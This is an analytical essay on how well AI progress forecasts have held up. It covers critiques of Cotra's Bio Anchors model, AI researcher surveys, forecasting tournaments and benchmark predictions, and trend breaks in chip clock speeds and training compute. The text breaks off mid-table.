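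Crox's other scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035. In the fastest, AI would be able to automate every task by the end of 2026, but by early December it was clear that this would not happen.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less. Across six models, the compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which means algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

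Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She reasoned that image classification was a narrow problem with a clear score, so large groups of researchers could work on it directly. They could not work directly on a transformative model, which she thought might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment and expected some readers to prefer shortening the halving time instead.

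We can separate the effect of the adjustment from the effect of the curve. If Alexander's 3.6 is right, and 1.3 of it is algorithmic progress, physical compute must account for growth of about 2.8 times a year. Keeping that fixed gives the following times for the twelve orders of magnitude:

| Algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's adjusted rate | 1.3 times | 22 |
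| Image classifiers, without the adjustment | 1.7 times | 18 |
| Epoch's measurement | 3.0 times | 13 |

Cotra's adjustment added about four years, and the choice of curve added another five. Correcting the growth of physical compute as well brings the total down to 12. Extending the image-classifier trend without adjustment would have produced a better forecast than Cotra's, but still one that was much too slow.

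Cotra also had to judge which measured trend would apply to a model that didn't exist yet. Hernandez and Brown had looked at other tasks, mostly harder than matching AlexNet, and found halving times from 25 days to six months. Even a six-month halving time means a fourfold gain each year, which is faster than Epoch's figure. Alexander thinks the AlexNet trend was slow because researchers had already made the simplest improvements on what had become an easy task, while harder tasks had more left to improve.

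The only other systematic study she knew of, published by Katja Grace in 2013, covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning. A colleague who knew its results thought they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. The AlexNet result also seemed to support the focus on compute. In its guide, Epoch AI contrasts the 44-fold gain in algorithms since 2012 with a ten-billion-fold increase in training compute since 2010.

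One reader of Alexander's retrospective suspected that Cotra had started with a date in mind, and that if the algorithmic figure had been higher, she might have changed another input to keep the answer respectable. Alexander thought this unlikely because there were too few studies for her to have much choice, but the study she used also included faster results, so she had some. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls putting his own values into her spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. This shows that people could use the same model to support very different dates, though it isn't evidence of her motives.

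Epoch's figure of three times a year is also an estimate. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by comparing published models, which differ in both algorithms and compute. If developers with better algorithms also use more compute, some of the algorithmic gain is attributed to compute and progress is underestimated, while the bias is reversed if they use less. Some improvements also save proportionally more compute at larger scales, so there may be no single yearly multiplier. And progress in language models may not be the same as progress towards a transformative model, which Cotra needed to estimate.

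### A complicated model with a few weak inputs

Two critics had noticed that the result depended on uncertain inputs. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing power keeps growing for long enough, it will eventually pass any finite requirement, however strange. Alexander replied that the model is still useful because it calculates when that would happen. He also expects human-level AI to arrive before Moore's law fails, in which case the model's reliance on Moore's law won't have mattered much.

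Nostalgebraist made a better point almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. He was wrong about the main source of the error, but he was right that the amount of detail elsewhere in the model was little evidence of how reliable the date was.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress. Cotra had given a wide range for the compute requirement but no range for how fast developers would approach it. In the simplified example, if she had thought yearly algorithmic gains of 1.3 and 3.0 times equally likely, half her probability would have gone to 2042 and half to 2033. The full model would have spread the dates out more,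 but it would still have given much more than 8% to the years before 2030.

Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data. Cotra let readers change the inputs and informally test how sensitive the date was to them, but most people who quoted the median probably never tried it.

A later objection concerns Cotra's starting point, her estimate of how efficiently the algorithms of 2020 used compute compared with the brain. She put them about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind, give or take one. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, noticed that much of the evidence was not about algorithms, including comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and of solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have produced much the same gap in 2000 or 2040.

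This uncertainty matters more now that algorithmic progress looks fast. Over 20 years, algorithms improve by a factor of about 190 if they improve 1.3 times a year, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion if they improve three times a year. At the faster rate, an estimate that could apply equally to the algorithms of 2000 or 2020 could be wrong by more than nine orders of magnitude. If the algorithms of 2020 were further behind the brain than Cotra thought, the true compute requirement was higher, and this error would partly cancel the one in the growth rate. If they were closer, the two errors would add up.

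Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals of various brain sizes, and those comparisons would have changed as AI improved. This connects the estimate somewhat to the state of AI in 2020, but nobody has shown how strongly. Correcting only the growth rate assumes that the guess about the starting gap was sound.

### Do the strange anchors cancel out?

In 2026, a critic replying to Alexander on the forum LessWrong objected to the method itself. Rough estimates that multiply several guesses can be surprisingly accurate, because guesses that are too high partly offset those that are too low. If each of five guesses is typically off by a factor of two, in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But this works only if every guess has some connection to the truth. The critic argued that the amount of computation done by ancient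 worms has no bearing on the amount needed to train an AI.

Alexander argued that the extreme anchors hardly affect the result. The lifetime anchor makes the date earlier and the evolution anchor makes it later, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same median. The LessWrong reply compared this to an economist whose growth forecast is sensible in the middle of its range but includes the return of Christ at one end and the arrival of aliens at the other. Even if the extremes cancel out, they would make a finance minister doubt the middle as well.

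The arithmetic supports Alexander on the median. A tenfold error in an anchor moves the date by less than two years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, and by about one year if it grows 10.7 times. Only a very large error in the central anchors would match the effect of the wrong growth rate. But this doesn't show that those anchors are right. METR's measurements suggest that AI has already mastered most tasks that take people seconds without becoming transformative, which counts against the shortest horizons. There is no similar evidence yet on whether horizons of days or months are long enough.

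### New methods that nobody could put in the model

The best-known critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. He distrusted the anchors and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. No amount of spending would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900, but by 1920 people knew how to build one. He also argued that the date should be earlier than Cotra's, because deep learning might succeed sooner than she thought, and if it was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first.

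Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error but not about its cause. In his view, progress between 2020 and 2026 came mostly from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed, and no new paradigm appeared. He considers the reasoning models introduced in 2024 too small a change to explain the error.

Yudkowsky answered that his argument had never required a break with deep learning. He had written in his original essay that a fairly small change would be enough if it made the compute needed for a given result halve faster than every two years. He was right by that test, because Epoch's figure means that the compute needed halved about every eight months. He added that he had foreseen models that learn to reason by trial and error, but had left the idea out of the essay to avoid drawing attention to it. That claim can't count as a forecast, since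 nobody could check it at the time.

People still disagree about how much the reasoning models contributed. According to the LessWrong reply, GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The reply's explanation for much of the recent progress is computation at the time of use, which Bio Anchors doesn't include. A commenter objected that this source of progress is limited, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Cotra's method left out an important input if the reply is right, but if Alexander is right, the method was sound and one of its inputs had the wrong value.

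Yudkowsky's argument was also less specific than Cotra's. It implied a date before 2050 but gave no year and no rate of progress to check along the way. Cotra published each assumption separately, so Crox and Alexander could find the mistake in Bio Anchors.

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report, but argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method could still put limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Epoch AI similarly suggested treating its estimate as a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach and one that needs less compute might work sooner. Nothing that has happened since 2020 contradicts 2050 as a late limit. But Cotra had also published 2050 as a median, with only an 8% chance of transformative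 AI before 2030, and the faster growth of effective compute has undermined those probabilities.

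## Tournaments and surveys of AI progress, 2016 to 2026

Surveys and tournaments ask about the next few years as well as the distant future, so many of their forecasts can already be checked. Since 2016, AI researchers, superforecasters and interested amateurs have predicted exam results, coding scores and company revenues. The organisers seldom published a trend forecast alongside the human ones, but readers can often estimate the forecast a simple trend would have given.

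### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked the same questions in 2022 and surveyed a much larger group in 2023. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Only 45 of the 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so some of the change in answers may come from asking different people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey.

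| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines outperform humans at every task | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The surveyed researchers' forecast of when AI would outperform humans at every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. Training compute had grown steadily throughout, so the researchers were probably reacting to what the new products could do.

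The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which GPT-4 could do in 2023. They expected it to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in about 2050. By July 2025 AI had reached gold-medal level in the equivalent contest for school pupils. But they also expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by about 2019, and robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. Neither had happened by the second survey. Both tasks depend on predicting how physical objects will behave.

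By early 2023, about as many milestones had come earlier than forecast as later. The median forecasts for the 2016 survey's narrower milestones had a Brier score of 0.21 at that point, where lower is better. Putting 50% on everything would have scored 0.25, and choosing at random among the survey's three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) would have scored about 0.36. Moving every forecast earlier or later made the score worse, so the researchers were not biased in one direction. Few of these milestones had a measured trend leading up to them, so trend-based forecasts could hardly have competed with the researchers' judgement.

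AI researchers' forecasts were much worse for mathematical research. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Extrapolating from past results would not have helped, because AI had never solved a problem of this kind before.

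### Two exams and two years

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a cleaner test in 2021. He paid experienced forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be each summer. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
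|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters expected about half of the actual rise on MMLU and about an eighth of the actual rise on MATH. Both results fell in the far tails of their probability distributions. They did better on the other two benchmarks, which measured how well AI recognises actions in videos and resists images altered to fool it. Those results fell towards the edges of their ranges, but the forecasters had not considered them nearly impossible.

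A forecast of no change would have been even further off on both exams. Extrapolating the trend was hard in 2021 because MATH was only a few months old.

Nobody registered AI researchers' forecasts for the first year, so the common claim that they were also too low, which Sarma and colleagues make, can't be checked directly. Steinhardt thought the typical researcher would have been even further off than the Hypermind forecasters, and gave indirect evidence for this.

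In mid-2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following July. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, both near the middle. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers in general were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The researchers seem to have learned more than the superforecasters from one year of surprising results, though two benchmarks are a small sample.

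In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which looked from six months to more than six years ahead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and found that the forecasts had no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. The famous underestimates were on a few language and mathematics benchmarks, which people remember because the scores rose so quickly.

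### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, who get six very hard problems over two days. In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal there by 2025. Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden advances, put it above 16%. Both restated their numbers publicly in February 2022.

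A few months later the same question came up in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded people for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that there were 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

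| Forecaster | Probability of gold by then | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | above 16% | below 0.71 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | below 8% | above 0.85 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

All of them thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely. The experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, five and ten years too late. Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's and about seven times the superforecasters'. That is some evidence for his view of how AI progresses, but one event can't settle such a broad disagreement.

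Christiano's belief in smooth progress didn't help him here because AI systems had solved only a few olympiad problems by then, so he had no trend to extrapolate. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored one point short of gold. A forecaster who waited for that result could have given a far higher probability, with a year still to go.

### The 2022 tournament as a whole

Participants forecast 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. The organisers scored these in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Four of the AI questions concerned benchmarks or the olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

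| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. This may partly be because the superforecasters were in the habit of expecting little change. They earned the name on geopolitical questions, where Tetlock's earlier work had found that predicting "more of the same" was hard to beat, but the same habit leads forecasters to underestimate progress when scores are rising fast.

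Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants, expert or not, did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

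This is the closest the record comes to a direct comparison between a stated rule and human judgement, and the rule did at least as well. But the 38 questions were unusually well suited to simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many were about rare events that did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. Progress in climate technology was also slower than participants expected. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

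The institute's summary gives one result for all 38 questions, so it does not show how extrapolation did on the AI questions alone. The "no change" forecast must have done badly on those, since the benchmark scores rose more than most people thought likely. Extrapolation probably did better, but whether it also beat the experts depends on how the algorithm treated benchmarks with only a few past scores.

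The tournament also did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100.

### A year of benchmarks and revenue

The website AI Digest invited readers to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes them as mostly junior AI professionals worried about catastrophe. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They volunteered through social media and a newsletter, so they do not represent AI researchers in general, but some were skilled forecasters, including Cotra, who came third.

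Respondents could also give 80% ranges, and the last column shows how many of those contained the answer.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
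| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and most of the ranges were about the right width. A forecast of no change would have been far off on every benchmark except SWE-bench Verified, where it would have missed by 9 points, compared with 7 for the median forecast. The RE-Bench result is a little less secure than it looks because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks.

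The respondents chose their own methods, so the survey can't show which method was better. But the two worst misses had nearly opposite causes. Among the few dozen people who explained their Cybench forecasts, some ignored the existing trend and argued only that the tasks looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. Extending the trend would have avoided both mistakes.

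For revenue, many people did extrapolate, assuming that sales would double or triple in a year. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still too low by a factor of 1.6.

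Forecasters also did less well on the risks and social effects of AI. The median respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 30% for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasters' Brier score on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

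People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than other forecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about when human-level machines will arrive.

### The expert panel, 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has surveyed experts on AI every month or so since June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping what these groups believe and why.

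In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

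The apparent five-year error is based on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was still much too low, but luck on a few problems could move the forecast date by years.

FrontierMath has several hundred problems, so luck matters less. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to have mastered it by the end of 2030. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was already 94% in September 2026.

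The panel's first survey also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Navier–Stokes solution came 14 years before the deadline. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems whose answers are known, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

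In April and May 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecast the longest task, as METR measures it, that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The record was then 1.5 hours. If it doubled every 196 days, as METR's 50% measure did from 2019 to 2025, it would reach 3.7 hours by 31 December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel's forecasts and the old trend were both too slow, by similar amounts.

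Revenue again exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. If the three companies in the AI Digest survey had repeated their 2025 growth, they would have reached about $145 billion by December. This crude trend correctly pointed to higher revenue than the superforecasters expected, though not necessarily to the right amount. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's other numbers overestimated progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put actual progress at 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%.

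These early results exaggerate how pessimistic the panel was, because a forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low can be proved wrong in May, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until January. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

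Question wording has also caused problems. According to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, then revised the claim after readers objected. The question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress, so the 23% was not a probability that the events themselves would happen.

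### Forecasting the forecasters

ForecastBench, which the same institute runs, compares AI systems with people at predicting real events. The panel has also forecast when AI will overtake the best human forecasters, a question for which a trend forecast already existed. According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the "extending-lines-on-graphs community" had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027. In a survey published in February 2026, the panel's median superforecaster expected it in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports these figures in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

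By July 2026, AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This supports the trend-based forecast so far, but does not show that AI has overtaken superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable with time.

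In a separate Metaculus contest with fresh human forecasts, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference was far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. If the trend holds, AI should be clearly ahead by the end of 2027. A clear human lead at that point would be evidence against the trend.

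### Benchmarks with no past

Many of the worst misses involved new benchmarks. Developers usually publish a benchmark when the best models still fail most of it, so the record begins with one or two low scores. A forecaster who says "the trend continues" could mean that scores will rise by the same number of points, by the same factor, or by something in between. Scores on MATH, for example, had gone from 7% to 50% by the summer of 2022. Adding the same number of points again gives 94% a year or so later, while multiplying by the same factor again gives an impossible 367%.

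One remedy is to work with odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, because odds can keep growing without taking the score past 100%. But the answer still depends heavily on where the record starts. FrontierMath appeared in late 2024 with a best score of 2%, and within a month OpenAI reported about 24% for its o3 model. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. Here is what a forecaster would then have expected for the end of 2026 by assuming that the odds would rise by the same factor again:

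| Starting point in late 2024 | Rise in the odds during 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, OpenAI's figure for o3 | 2.2-fold | 60% |
| 18.7%, Epoch AI's figure for o3 | 3.0-fold | 67% |
| 2%, before o3 | 34-fold | 96% |

The actual score of 94% in September 2026 fits the last row, but a forecaster at the end of 2025 had no reason from the data to start from before o3 instead of after it. The ordinary assumption of one year's progress from o3 would have been badly wrong.

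Forecasters who rely on judgement also have little evidence to go on, because they have to guess how hard a test will be for a machine from how hard it looks. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low among forecasts made before o3 and about 10% too high among those made after it. One of Epoch AI's analysts thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, since about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But those difficulty levels were a poor guide to what AI could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess the right answer from an informal argument. On OSWorld, cautious forecasters expected AI to struggle to interpret the screen, and didn't realise that it could do many of the tasks without looking at it.

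OSWorld also changed during the forecast period. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages.

Putting new and old benchmarks on one scale gives forecasters a longer trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's index of general capability does this, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without that kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. In early 2025 the faster trend was only a few months old, and Todd recalls not knowing whether it would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the two trends, which was too low because the faster one continued.

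## Trends that broke, 2004 to 2026

Todd had to guess whether a trend that had just steepened would stay steep. Forecasters have faced this problem several times since 2004, because the trends behind AI forecasts have both steepened and flattened. A lasting change in slope, called a trend break, can ruin a forecast even if the forecaster measured the old slope perfectly.

### Clock speeds stop rising, 2004

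A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chip rose from 33 MHz in 1990 to 3.8 GHz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. Twenty years later, the fastest ran at about 6.2 GHz, less than twice the 2004 speed.

The old trend depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to

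capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the charge it stores per volt. Dennard scaling means shrinking the transistor and lowering its voltage by the same factor. A chip can then hold more transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. In the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. Here is what happens in each case when a new generation of chips has transistors 0.7 times as wide:

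| Multiplied by | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

Heat that doubles every generation soon melts the chip, so manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed.

The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry's own plan, projected clock speeds of about 11.5 GHz in 2010 and nearly 29 GHz in 2016. Those figures were about three times the actual speeds of Intel's desktop chips in 2010 and more than six times in 2016. The roadmap set targets as well as making forecasts, which may explain some of the optimism. But heat was already a known problem. Patrick Gelsinger, an Intel executive, told a conference in 2001 that if trends continued, a chip would produce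 as much heat for its size as a nuclear reactor by 2005.

Computing per dollar kept improving because manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip. They used the extra transistors to build several processors side by side instead of one faster one. Graphics processing units (GPUs) take this approach furthest, which is why they suit neural networks.

The improvement in computing per dollar did slow down. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cites estimates that computing per dollar had grown tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century, but more recently only tenfold every 12 years or so. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) reports that Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, gave only 5% more standard-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Most of the gain in those years came from less precise arithmetic, which neural networks tolerate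 up to a point. Forecasts that extended the 1990s price trend would therefore also have been too optimistic, though far less so than the roadmap's forecasts of clock speeds.

### Training compute speeds up, around 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems built since 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in step with Moore's law, and then every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022.

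From 2010 to 2022, the old rate would have produced growth of about 110-fold, while the new rate produced about 50-million-fold. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2010 would have been too low by a factor of about 500,000 for 2022, and would have expected the 2022 level in about 2055. The old rate is uncertain because it comes from only 19 systems, but even the fastest rate that fits them would have given a forecast too low by a factor of more than 100,000.

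Nobody could have looked up the old trend line in 2010, because OpenAI did not assemble most of it until 2019, in an addendum to its *AI and compute* (2018). The closest thing to a forecast was Moravec's model, in which the computing power available to each researcher doubled every year, or grew 4,000-fold in 12 years. Moravec assumed a steady budget, but budgets began to grow after 2010.

The change came from training much larger neural networks, which graphics chips had made practical. These networks worked better, so researchers had a reason to use more chips. Epoch AI suggests that researchers could scale up quickly, without waiting for better hardware, because earlier experiments had been small compared with the computing power already available, but it isn't confident in this explanation.

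According to Sevilla and colleagues, researchers explained in 2005 why graphics chips would be useful for machine learning, and between 2009 and early 2012 leading speech-recognition groups came to expect major advances from deep learning. A specialist might have guessed from this evidence that training runs would grow faster, but none of it indicated a doubling time of five or six months.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling, 2018

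OpenAI published its analysis in May 2018, about six years after the new trend began by its estimate. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. On the fitted trend line, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year.

The post acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but argued that the trend could last several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, went further in testimony to a US House committee, which Carey quotes: "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". He said that this would need only proven hardware.

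Two months after the post appeared, Carey worked out how long anyone could afford the trend. The calculation needs only a starting cost, a maximum budget and

yearly growth in cost = yearly growth in compute ÷ yearly gain in computing per dollar

Carey rounded the doubling time to 3.5 months, which means compute grows 10.8-fold a year. The amount of computing a dollar could buy was growing between 1.2-fold a year (the recent rate) and 1.8-fold (the long-run rate), so the cost of the largest run would grow six- to ninefold a year. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million.

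| Largest possible budget | Cost grows ninefold a year | Cost grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google | 3.5 years | 4.2 years |
| $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP | 4.5 years | 5.5 years |

Carey's published dates are up to six months later than these because of an error in combining the two growth rates. On either set of dates, a private company would have run out of money before Brockman's five years were up. Specialised chips a thousand times cheaper to use would have added only three or four years.

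Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 with the prices Google charged for its AI chips. On the 3.4-month doubling trend, the largest training run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy, by October 2024. Its cost would exceed US GDP in June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, that would be delayed only until May 2027.

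The trend had already ended by then. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the largest training run had doubled in size less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's.

This apparent standstill was also misleading. AlphaGo Zero had used far more compute than anything else of its time, mostly to generate games against itself, so a trend line that ended with it was too steep and one that began with it was too flat. Sevilla and colleagues compared more systems and concluded that OpenAI had probably mixed two trends, one for ordinary models and one for a few very large models from big companies. After removing the two AlphaGo outliers, Epoch AI found that compute for the leading models had grown 4.2-fold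 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months.

GPT-4 provides a test of these rates. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations in May 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2 × 10^25. Starting from GPT-3, these are the forecasts that each rate would have given:

| Rate | Growth per year | Forecast for March 2023 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling | 11.5 times | 3 × 10^26 | 15 times too high |
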